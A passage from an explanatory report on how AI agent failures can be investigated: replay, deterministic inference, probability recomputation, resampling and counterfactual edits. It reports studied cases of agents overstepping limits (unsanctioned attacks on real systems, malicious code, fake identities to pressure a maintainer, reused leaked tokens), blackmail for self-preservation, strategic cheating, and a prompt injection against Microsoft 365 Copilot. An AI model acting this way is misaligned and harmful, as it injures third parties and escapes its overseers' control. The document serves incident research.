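| The program passes on every deletion request in the right format | System (scaffolding) | Read the code | Check each request against the type of ticket |
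| Training documents use "archive" and "remove" interchangeably | System (training data) | Search the provider's data | Retrain the model |

An investigator could confirm the first five without running the agent again, but that would show only that the factors were present, not that they contributed. The deletion tool clearly contributed, since the agent could not have used a tool it didn't have. The program's missing check did too, if a check would have blocked the request. But the phrase "clear out this customer" and the missing definition can only have made a misreading more likely. Their presence is a reason to suspect them, but a single transcript can't show how much they raised the probability. ICAO's definition of a contributing factor also depends on probability, since it covers factors whose absence would have made the accident or incident less likely.

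Systems safety works best for identifying conditions that allow harm. Its findings are less certain for conditions that affect how often the model makes mistakes. Ezell and colleagues describe their framework as a way to generate hypotheses, which investigators must then examine using detailed information about the incident. They also want developers to give investigators access to the same version of the model when an incident is serious enough to justify reconstructing.

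Ezell and colleagues applied their method to EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, using public information. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could name plausible factors in every category, such as scaffolding that failed to filter out the malicious text and the assistant's access to an inbox that anyone could email. But they could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden instructions as untrustworthy or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. Removing the instructions before they reach the model would help in either case, but training the model to recognise them would help only in the first.

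### The disposition stays in the model

The main objection to this approach is that it leaves the model unchanged. Supporters of the no-defect claim raise the same objection to confirming deletions. If the company handles 40,000 archive tickets a year, removing the deletion tool saves about 20 records, but the agent still misreads 800 tickets. If the company later lets the agent close accounts or issue refunds, the same tendency may cause a different kind of harm, which the earlier investigation will have done nothing to prevent. Other companies that use the same model are no safer unless they make the same change.

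Aviation has had this problem too. The unit on the Qantas aircraft sent false values to several systems, and the new algorithm protected only the flight control computers. On the 737, preventing one kind of reversal left another possible. The NTSB warned in 1999 that even the latest changes did not rule out other dangerous failures of the rudder system, so it asked for redundancy, which would help against faults nobody had identified. It also concluded that transport-category aircraft in general should be able to keep flying and land after a flight control jams in any position, unless the manufacturer shows such a jam to be extremely improbable.

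Defenders of the systems view can make equally general recommendations about agents. A regulator could require an independent check before an agent takes any irreversible action, whatever the reason for the action. The rule would apply to refunds and closed accounts as well as to deleted records, but its protection would depend on the quality of the check.

The framework of Ezell and colleagues also allows investigators to look beyond the surroundings. They note that system factors can be "responsible for entire classes of incidents", and give the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to produce the flattery. A recommendation about such factors could address the disposition itself, but identifying them requires access to the training process and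 experiments on the model, which the systems view was supposed to make unnecessary.

General rules about actions also have a limit that aviation's rules mostly don't. An aircraft has a known set of controls, and engineers can work out what happens if each one jams. A language model, however, can do harm through an ordinary answer. If the support agent misreads a customer's question and gives the wrong deadline for a refund claim, the company has no tool to remove and no irreversible command to intercept. It could have a person check every answer, but it would lose much of the reason for using an agent. For failures like this one, the remaining option is to make the misreading less frequent.

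## The view that logging and deterministic computation can restore replay

To make a misreading rarer, engineers have to study the model that produces it, which is easier if they can reproduce the failure at will. Many software engineers think they can. They reason that a computer follows its instructions, so if a second run goes differently, something must have changed, such as a random number, a tool's reply, or the order in which numbers were added. An operator who records all of these and holds them fixed should get the same run again. On this view, AI failures don't recur mainly because operators choose not to pay for the records and the slower computation.

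Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that has long analysed failures in physical systems, advises people investigating an AI failure to re-create it from preserved data, settings and model files, and to control the random seed. It doesn't describe a case in which anyone has done so. Better evidence comes from people who build serving software, the programs that run a model and answer users' requests.

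### What a seed fixes

The random numbers used in sampling come from a program that calculates them from a starting number, the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence. According to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, most modern serving software samples by adding random noise to the scores. For each token i, the software draws a random number g_i from a fixed distribution, multiplies it by the temperature T and adds it to the token's score z_i. It then picks the token with the highest total:

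next token = the i with the largest z_i + T × g_i

Mathematically, this gives each token the same chance of being selected as the usual formula does. Fixing the seed fixes the noise, so the choice depends only on the scores. The support agent misreads the ticket in 1 run of 50, but with the seed from a failed run and identical scores, it would misread the ticket every time.

Recording a seed is easy. The software could pick a new seed for each request and log it, so users would still get varied answers. Getting identical scores is harder.

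### Why the scores differ

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the differences to rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each addition.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1234 and rounds this to 1230. The same happens with each remaining 4, so the total is 1230. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair again rounds to 1230, but the second pair makes 8, and 1230 plus 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. The exact answer is 1242.

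The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. A graphics chip has many processing units, and a single request often can't keep them all busy, so servers process requests from many users together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with a chip that has two units and requests that each need four numbers added. If there is only one request, the software gives each unit two of the numbers and then combines the results. If there are four, each unit has enough work without splitting a request, so it adds all four numbers of a request in sequence. With the numbers above, the same request would get 1240 when processed alone and 1230 in the batch of four.

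The batch size depends on other users' requests. A server admits new requests and drops finished ones after every token, so a user who sends the same prompt with the same settings an hour later will probably be in a batch of a different size.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result every time. Many programmers attribute variation in a model's answers to the chip's units finishing in an unpredictable order, but the calculation that scores tokens normally avoids the type of addition in which that order matters. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would therefore give the same answers, so the variation comes from something an operator can control.

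Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), however, found in *BlockLock* that an Nvidia H100 chip could give varying answers even when a request ran alone. The variation stopped when they switched off the chip's default routine for one part of the calculation. In one case, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which reversed the order of the two leading tokens and changed the rest of the text.

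A small change in a token's score alters the text only when two tokens are nearly tied, but one altered token can change most of what follows. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again amid other traffic. A request's two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference and hardly at all after it.

Wording changes much more often than the final answer does. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero under three levels of traffic. The text changed on 790 problems and the answer on 33. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that required a function call, which is how an agent operates a tool. Changing only the batch shape altered the call in two of them. An investigator who reruns an incident at temperature zero will therefore usually see the same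 action. But if traffic caused the failure, the incident is one of the exceptions, and the failure probably won't recur in the rerun.

### What identical answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with published weights, at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

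The company then replaced the routines that add numbers with versions that add them in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 answers were identical. The company measured the slowdown with a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, on one chip. Producing 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the new routines, or 42 seconds after the company improved one of them.

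Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, adopted the approach. In January 2026 Gond and colleagues showed how much it could slow a busy server. In their test, SGLang handled eleven requests at 931 tokens per second. If one of them required a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the speed fell to 415. They suggested that slowdowns like this might explain why operators had "largely confined" deterministic computation to debugging and verification. Their own system generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them in blocks of a fixed shape, and redoes any that differ. More than half of the requests needed no redoing, and requests that don't need reproducible answers skip the check.

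Later in 2026 the overhead of deterministic computation fell further. DeepSeek built batch-invariant routines into both the training and the serving of its V4 models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead of generating tokens this way as negligible, which is the company's own assessment. Zhao and colleagues, some of whom work at Tencent, kept the fast routines and padded every batch to the same size during generation. On three large models, their system processed 15 to 324 percent more text per second than vLLM's deterministic mode, but it loses this advantage when few requests are running. They tested whether answers matched on 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens per answer, which is weak evidence for agents that write thousands of tokens.

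Xin and colleagues report the most relevant result for incident analysis, because they also tested sampling at temperature 1. They recorded the seeds and reran 512 answers from each of three models in different batches, and every answer matched exactly. The models produced 8 to 16 percent less text per second than with the standard software. At temperature zero, their system took 4 to 17 percent longer per token than the standard software, whereas the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took from 1.67 to about 10 times as long. The system's speed depends on tuning it to its traffic. In one test, long documents took four times as long with settings tuned for short chats as with settings tuned for long documents.

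These results support the engineers' claim that operators who run their own servers can choose whether the arithmetic is reproducible. A company that uses a model through a provider's service does not have that choice. Zhao and colleagues also promise identical answers only when the weights, settings, chips and software are the same and the model is divided among the same number of chips. A provider that upgrades its servers will therefore lose exact replay of earlier runs unless it keeps some of the old equipment.

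*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats this as a governance question about which steps must be deterministic to meet a given requirement and how much overhead that would add. A regulator could, for example, require determinism only for agents that can take irreversible actions, so most traffic would run at full speed.

### What an exact replay of an agent needs

The model's arithmetic is only part of an agent's run. An exact replay needs all of the following:

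- **The weights.** The name of a model doesn't identify them well enough. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison of companies that served the model Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool calls were only 61 to 72 percent similar to those of a reference version. A useful version identifier has to point to one set of weights stored at one numerical precision, and somebody has to keep that set.
- **The serving software and hardware.** This includes the version of each program, the type of chip and the number of chips that share the model.
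- **The seed and sampling settings.** *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends recording both the settings that the user requested and those that the software actually sent to the provider, and warns that a seed doesn't guarantee an exact repeat. The software must tie the seed to the individual request. In SGLang's deterministic mode, Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers changed when another request in the batch used a different sampling method.
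- **The full prompt.** The model's input includes the standing instructions, the definitions of the tools, any retrieved documents and the conversation so far, in the exact form in which the software assembled them.
- **Every tool reply.** Error messages count too, because the agent reacts to them.
- **Timing.** A login can expire or a slow tool can trigger a second attempt, so the record needs the order of events and any clock reading that affected the run. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which sets out conditions for replaying systems of several agents, requires a record of scheduling decisions but doesn't require the replay to repeat the original network delays.

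### Recording agents and replaying them

Developers can avoid much of this by saving the model's output instead of running the model again. Chawla and Koul (2026), the two Microsoft engineers who described the share-trading agent, present a tool in *Chronicle* that saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and choice of next step. A developer can then run the agent's program with the saved outputs in place of the model. The model's part is still only playback, but the program around it runs again.

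The developer can also run chosen steps with new code. In the share-trading case, the developer sends the recorded request to sell 1,000 shares to a new version of the order tool that caps the value of an order, and the tool blocks the sale. The same test fails with the old tool. Adora Nwodo wants this kind of test for changed prompts, although here it tests a change to the program.

Recording adds 23 microseconds to each step, so speed is no reason to avoid it. But Chawla and Koul's evidence is limited because they built the six incidents themselves and simulated the model. A recording also tests only the situation it captured. They made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, and for 110 of these, no test based on the recordings could have detected a difference. Their tool doesn't capture tool calls that run in parallel or calls that the developer forgot to mark, and its replays can go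 wrong if a step depends on a clock or database that isn't part of its recorded input.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tested replay on failures they had not constructed. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of agents working in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as email and music. The agents had acted by writing code, so Liu and Lu reran the recorded code in fresh copies of the apps, without a model. They counted a replay as successful if the printed output, the changes to the databases and the final test result all matched the archive.

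With the archive's declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs replayed successfully. When Liu and Lu reset the random number generator before every step, 68 did. Most of the difference came from the random expiry time in login tokens, the strings an app issues when someone signs in. Among the 30 runs with more than one login request, 1 replayed with the declared settings and 27 with the resets. If printed text didn't have to match, the totals were 66 with the declared settings and 70 with the resets. Most of the unsuccessful replays had therefore printed a different string but still ended with the same data in the apps.

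Replays that passed every check could also behave differently afterward. Liu and Lu took one run that had passed every check under both methods and made both copies send the same password-reset request. The replies were identical, but the apps stored different reset codes because their random number generators had reached different positions. In another experiment on this run, they logged out of both copies and then tried to use an earlier login token. One copy accepted it and changed a playlist, while the other refused it. Both findings come from this single run.

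A bigger problem is that live tools may no longer give the original replies, because the outside world changes. Recorded replies are enough only while the agent makes the same requests, so *Replayable Financial Agents* calls for a rule on how to handle any others. The support agent's record, for example, contains its lookups for one customer. If the agent instead searches the ticket history during a rerun, there is no recorded reply, and the investigator needs a copy of the database from that day.

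A company can copy its own database, but it usually can't recreate a public website as it stood at the time, another company's service, or the reply a customer might have sent to an email. Replaying a run with live tools can also repeat the harm, so Chawla and Koul advise developers to point destructive tools at an isolated test system. Because a replay can differ from the original run in these ways, *Causal Agent Replay* reports how often a replayed agent takes the same action as the original and doesn't claim that the whole run is reproducible.

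### Recomputing probabilities from the recorded tokens

One method falls between playback and exact replay and requires neither a seed nor a second failure. A model's scores for the next token depend only on the text before it, so an investigator who has the recorded text and the weights can calculate the scores at every position by feeding the whole text through the model in one pass. Applying the sampling settings to these scores gives the probabilities from which the software drew each token. The pass also produces the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model calculates on the way to the scores. Karvonen and colleagues note that processing text this way is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

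For the deletion, the investigator would find where the agent misdescribed the ticket and see that the model had assigned the wrong reading a probability of 2 percent. With the confusingly worded ticket, the probability would have been 60 percent. The investigator can therefore tell whether a misreading was an unlikely draw or one the model was likely to make, even if it never happens again.

The recomputed figures are not exact, because the investigator's chips and software may add numbers in a different order. Qi and colleagues describe a case in which a score shifted by 0.125. If the score of one reading shifted by that much, the odds at temperature 1 would change by a factor of 1.13, and the 2 percent would come out between 1.8 and 2.3 percent. Karvonen and colleagues generated answers on one system and checked them on others using the same seed. More than 98 percent of the tokens were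 the ones the checking system would have chosen. One combination of model and software produced larger differences, so investigators should use the operator's own software if they can.

A recomputed probability is also not a failure rate. The agent could have misread the ticket in other words and still deleted the record.

The investigator must also rebuild exactly what the model read. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) gives an example using saved turns from an agent based on QwQ-32B, a model with published weights. The researchers had each turn's messages, tool definitions and reasoning, along with the recorded number of input tokens. Because the software may drop reasoning from earlier turns, they chose the reconstruction whose length matched that number before capturing the activations. This check is easy, but two different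 texts can have the same length.

Recomputation can also reveal faults in the serving software. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. A transcript from that server would look like a model failure, but the recomputed probabilities would show that the software had skipped the most likely tokens. In their own tests, Karvonen and colleagues used the seed to detect within 300 tokens that a server was running a model with heavily compressed weights.

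Without the seed, the check is weaker because a provider could write any text, run it through the model and hand over matching activations. These would show that the model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

### What each kind of record allows

The table applies this to the support agent, for an investigator who can use everything listed. Real investigations may not have had all of it on record. Each row from the third onwards adds to the row above it.

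| What the operator kept | What an investigator can recover | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome only | The fact that the customer's record is gone | The steps that led to the deletion |
| The full transcript, with all inputs and tool replies | Playback, and tests of new program code against the recorded outputs | The probability of each step |
| The weights | Probabilities and activations at every token, with small numerical differences | Proof that the model wrote the text |
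| The seed and sampling settings | A check of each token against the one the model would have chosen, with more than 98 percent agreement in tests by Karvonen and colleagues | A guarantee of identical output |
| The same software and chips, with batch-invariant computation | Exact replay of the model's text, using the recorded tool replies | Runs that depart from the recorded path |
| A copy of the databases that the tools used | New runs that take a different path | Replies from people and outside services |

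### Replay repeats a failure without explaining it

If the company kept everything in the table, an analyst could replay the run a thousand times and see the agent delete the record every time. This would settle whether the agent did it, and several laboratories could study the same failure, as they can with a cracked bearing. But each replay would produce the same text as the transcript, so the analyst still wouldn't know why the model gave the wrong reading a probability of 2 percent. Whether activations can help explain that is a separate question. The laboratory tests on the Boeing 737's rudder unit were informative because engineers, after finding that the unit worked under normal conditions, changed the temperature until a sleeve stuck.

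Defenders of replay can answer that replay makes such experiments possible, because if everything else stays fixed, any difference in the result must come from the one thing the analyst changed. This works well for program code, as in the share-trading test, but it can mislead when the change affects the model's input.

Suppose the company adds a sentence to the agent's instructions that cuts the chance of a misreading from 2 percent to 1 percent. The analyst replays the run with the original seed, so the same random number decides the same choice. That number produced a misreading at 2 percent, and there is an even chance that it will produce one at 1 percent too, so the new sentence could fail this part of the test even though it halves the risk.

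A useless sentence could do better if it led the model to write even one extra word before describing the ticket. Every later random number would then fall on a different word, making the replay a fresh draw. The agent would archive the record correctly in 1,999 out of 2,000 such runs, and the analyst would almost certainly conclude that the sentence had worked.

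## The view that a failure should be studied as a rate

Several thousand runs with the new sentence in the instructions and several thousand without it can show whether the sentence lowers the risk, which a single replay can't. People who work this way see the deletion as one draw from a probability distribution, and they want to explain the distribution. They can accept Microsoft's remark that the root cause is a probability distribution, because an investigator can measure a distribution.

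In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in the case of models that reason in writing before they answer. Most research on such models looks at one chain of thought per question or averages a handful, although the same prompt could have led to many others. Macar and colleagues consider a single sample inadequate for working out what caused an answer.

A single run can also look better than it should. Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In one, an internal research model attacked systems that its reasoning described as simulated, until it concluded that they were real and stopped at once. Anyone reading only that transcript would think the model stops when it recognises a real target. But when Anthropic reran the model from points within the transcript, it kept attacking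 in most of the new runs, so the company now thinks the model may have stopped the first time by luck.

### Drug reactions that do not return

Doctors have long had to deal with harms that don't recur on demand. By the usual estimates, the antibiotic chloramphenicol stops the bone marrow from making blood cells in one patient in 20,000 to 40,000. Giving it to a hundred volunteers would almost certainly not reproduce the reaction. Researchers established the link by comparing how often the illness occurs in people who have and haven't taken the drug, which didn't require knowing why one patient fell ill and thousands of others stayed well. Doctors now reserve chloramphenicol for serious infections.

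Medicine also has a method for single cases. In a rechallenge, a doctor gives a drug again to a patient who has recovered from a suspected reaction to it and watches whether the reaction returns. On a widely used scale that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, a higher score means the drug is more likely to have caused the reaction. A reaction that returns adds two points, and one that doesn't return subtracts one. The scale has nine other questions, such as whether the patient improved after stopping the drug and whether something else could explain the illness, so the drug can still rate as a probable cause when the reaction doesn't return.

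Rechallenge can kill a patient if the reaction was severe, so doctors seldom use it for dangerous reactions. The first dose may also have changed the patient's immune system, so the second dose may not repeat the conditions of the first. Neither problem arises with the support agent, which can delete records from a copy of the database without harming a customer. Its weights don't change between runs, so the thousandth run starts from the same state as the first.

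### How many runs it takes

If a failure has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure has probability p on each independent run, the number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once is n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p), which is roughly 3 divided by p for rare failures.

| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 100 runs | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95 percent chance |
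|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 92 percent | almost 100 percent | 119 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4.9 percent | 39 percent | 5,990 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent | about 3 million |

The support agent's deletion, which happens in about 1 in 2,000 runs, is in the middle row. If twenty analysts each sent the ticket a hundred times, about nineteen would report that they couldn't reproduce the failure. Even 2,000 runs, which produce one deletion on average, have a 37 percent chance of producing none.

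Still, 5,990 runs of 2,000 tokens come to about 12 million tokens. A server could generate them in under four hours at the 931 tokens per second that Gond and colleagues measured for eleven simultaneous requests.

Seeing the failure takes far fewer runs than measuring its rate. An analyst who found three deletions in 5,990 runs could conclude only that the true rate was probably between 1 in 9,700 and 1 in 680. To estimate the rate to within a fifth of its true value, with 95 percent confidence, the analyst would need about 96 deletions, which would take about 192,000 runs and nearly five days on the same server.

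### Starting in the middle of the run

Investigators who have the transcript can avoid most of this work by giving the model the recorded text up to the point where it misdescribed the ticket and letting it generate the rest. From there the agent deletes the record in 1 run of 40, so 119 runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one deletion.

The 1 in 40 applies only to runs in which the agent has already misread the request, so the investigator has to multiply it by the chance of a misreading to get the overall rate. Measuring each step separately takes about 17,000 runs, compared with 192,000 runs from the ticket alone for the same precision. About half of the 17,000 can stop once the agent has described the request.

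This shortcut can give the wrong rate because the 1 in 40 is an average over every way the agent might misread the ticket, while the recorded run contains only one. The wording of that misreading may be more likely than most to lead to a deletion. For example, a description that says "delete" probably leads to the deletion tool more often than one that says "clear". Investigators who want the overall rate should collect misreadings from the runs that start at the ticket and continue from each of them. The product will be too low if the agent can also delete records without misreading the ticket.

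Resampling from successive points in a run also shows where it went wrong. In the invented case, the chance of a deletion is 1 in 2,000 when the agent receives the ticket, 1 in 40 after the misdescription, and close to certain once the agent starts writing the call to the deletion tool. Macar and colleagues applied this idea to every sentence of a model's reasoning, using a test scenario in which models blackmail someone by threatening to expose an affair, apparently to preserve themselves. For each of four models with published weights, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Another model sorted the endings into six categories.

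If removing an idea from the reasoning changes how often the model ends in blackmail, the idea mattered. But models often come back to the same idea a few sentences later, so deleting it once proves little. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, and counted how many attempts that took. They then compared the endings without the idea (P) and with the sentence present (Q) using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

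D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over the possible endings x, and the result is zero if P and Q are identical.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as one in which the model put its own survival above other ethical considerations, were the easiest to remove, taking one to four attempts. Removing them had almost no effect, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. With only two possible endings, each about equally likely, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more influence. Someone reading one of these transcripts could easily have blamed the model's concern for its survival, which is a reason for caution about the motives a model states. The result comes from one fictional scenario, and a simpler measure that ignored repetition rated every category of sentence about equally important.

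Sometimes a failure builds up over many sentences of a model's reasoning. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They picked 40 questions on which the hint changed the answers, and for each one a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied longer and longer portions of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers each time. The share of hinted answers usually climbed gradually, so an investigator wouldn't find a single moment when such a run went wrong.

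### Changing one part of the input

A counterfactual edit changes only one part of the input. The investigator then resamples to see whether the failure rate changes. To find out how much the ticket's phrase "clear out this customer" contributed to the deletion, the investigator runs the ticket many times as written and many times with "archive this customer" instead.

Suppose the edit lowers the misreading rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200. The original phrase then quadrupled the risk of a misreading, which makes it a contributing factor by ICAO's definition. With about 860 runs of each version, a standard statistical test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting the same fourfold difference in deletions would take about 35,000 runs of each version. It is therefore better to count a common early symptom, provided that the edit doesn't also change how often the symptom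 leads to harm.

*Model Incrimination* (2026) turns this into a protocol for answering a harder question, whether a model that did something alarming had malign intent or was merely confused. Investigators read the chain of thought to find possible explanations, then test them by changing the model's environment. Because nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, they accept an explanation when several independent experiments support it.

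The researchers practised on six test environments in which agents behaved in worrying ways. They concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took shortcuts because it tended to choose actions that required less effort. They also concluded that the strongest models cheated on their tasks strategically and weaker ones did not. They found no evidence that Kimi took the shortcuts believing that the user would object, but possible flaws in their tests limited their confidence in that finding.

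An Alignment Forum post by the researchers Aditya and Gerson describes one such investigation in detail. They asked a related model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email seeking investment for a company. The company's files included a legal review, which revealed that the biggest client used the company's product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65 percent of runs the model blew the whistle, for instance by adding the information to the email. The model's reasoning suggested many possible motives, including ethics, the law and the interests of investors.

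When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate fell to zero. Removing only the ethically troubling content cut it to 35 percent, a drop about three times as large as that from any other single edit. Bringing the rate to about 3 percent took several edits together. Moving the surveillance from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate from 18 to 13 percent once the researchers had removed several other factors. This resembles Cook's description of accidents with several contributors, and it means an investigator who tests factors only one at a time can miss some.

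The disclosure rate also varied with the recipient. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88 percent of runs when the email went to the board, 29 percent when it went to a reporter and 11 percent when it went to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake played a part, since a model acting only on ethics would have disclosed at more similar rates.

They also point out the method's main weakness, which is that it can be hard to tell what an edit has changed. A reader associates Myanmar with a particular government, legal system and history of persecution, so replacing the name changes all of these at once. The support ticket has the same problem on a smaller scale. "Archive this customer" differs in meaning from "clear out this customer" but also repeats the name of the archiving tool, and the edit alone can't show which difference mattered.

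*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that runs such experiments automatically, with much less human effort. It collects 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigator model flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each flagged behaviour, editing the prompt and measuring how the rate of the behaviour changes. Finally, a separate judge model scores how well the results support the proposed explanation. In one case, Google's Gemma model kept making the same coding error, and CHIVE traced it to misleading parameter names.

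The researchers ran thousands of these investigations but rely only on the measured rates. They don't treat the written explanations as established, because a model wrote them and many probably omit something or are partly wrong. To test whether investigators could skip the measuring, they showed a model the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. They also gave the model three tools that read the target's activations, but none led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone. Most of the behaviours were simple, so the tools might do better on complicated ones, but the researchers advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive.

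Training two models to predict which edits would change their own behaviour worked better. Both improved substantially, even on kinds of prompts absent from their training. An investigator could use such predictions to decide which edits to test first.

Thirty responses are enough to study common behaviours. A rate near 50 percent, measured over 30 responses, is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. A failure as rare as the deletion would appear in only 1.5 percent of batches of 30, so a system like CHIVE would almost always miss it unless someone supplied a transcript to start from.

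### Edits to the model's own reasoning

Investigators may also want to edit what the model wrote, for example by inserting "Wait, the ticket asks me to archive this record" after the misdescription. But the model might never have written that sentence there, and Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy. An on-policy edit uses text the model could plausibly have produced at that point. They obtain this text by sampling many continuations and keeping those with the intended meaning.

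They compared the two in the blackmail scenario and in a whistleblowing scenario, inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other models or from other runs of the same model had almost no effect on what the models finally did. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, 25 to 28 percent of the handwritten and borrowed sentences left the reasoning around them unchanged, compared with 11 percent of the resampled ones. The models tended to ignore or quickly overwrite text that didn't fit.

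So an investigator who inserts a handwritten doubt and sees no change may be wrong to conclude that doubt would not have helped. Resampling avoids this mistake but can be slow, because if the model almost never expresses doubt at that point, the investigator will need to draw a great many samples to find one that does.

The objection is weaker for changes to a ticket or an instruction, because people write those, and "archive this customer" is an ordinary request. It becomes stronger again if the investigator changes the ticket but keeps the reasoning the agent wrote about the old one. The agent would then read a request to archive followed by its own remark about the phrase "clear out", a combination that could never have occurred.

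### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests new models, found a real case in July 2026 while running security exercises in which agents had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. The agents had internet access, and the developers' safety filters were turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

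Ten affected runs out of 122 is a rate of 8.2 percent. If every run were an independent draw with the same probability, Wilson's formula, a standard method for calculating such ranges, would give a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.4 percent. But the runs were not alike, because AISI was testing seven models on two simulated networks. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, accounted for 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine affected Mythos 5 runs, which leaves one for Sol and none for the other five models.

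| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95 percent interval, if those runs were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21 percent | 11 to 35 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3 percent | 0.5 to 15 percent |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 percent | 0 to 8 percent |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8 percent | 4.5 to 14.4 percent |

The overall figure describes none of the models well, and even the figure for Mythos 5 combines runs under different conditions. In some runs, an error in the prompt implied that the agent could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks such near-impossible tasks encourage agents to overstep, though some also did so with correct instructions.

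The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where developers share code, inviting other agents to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used this material. According to OpenAI (2026), the Sol agent used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public view, which it could not have done if the runs had been isolated. When one run makes the next more likely to fail, 43 runs contain less information than 43 independent runs would, and the true interval is wider than the formula gives. AISI declined to estimate how likely such behaviour would be in other settings.

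Later experiments give a better idea of the rates. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 percent of these runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The 83 percent is higher than the 21 percent in the table partly because the replays started well into the run. Comparing the models is more useful, since all started from the same text.

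AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of the agent's actions so far and let it continue. The researchers then repeatedly made counterfactual edits to the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, but the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). This result is strong evidence against the explanation that the model attacked because it lacked this information, and it suggests that stating the information more clearly in the prompt would not prevent another attack.

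The same method led to a different diagnosis for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in an incident that Anthropic investigated earlier. Its reasoning correctly identified the company as real but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the rate fell significantly. Stating more clearly which systems were off limits would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7.

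### Failures too rare to resample

It would take about three million runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure again. The long runs that Anthropic assessed lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even 119 complete repetitions of the shortest would take about 50 days of computing. A company with millions of users will see failures this rare, but an outside investigator probably can't afford to reproduce them from the beginning.

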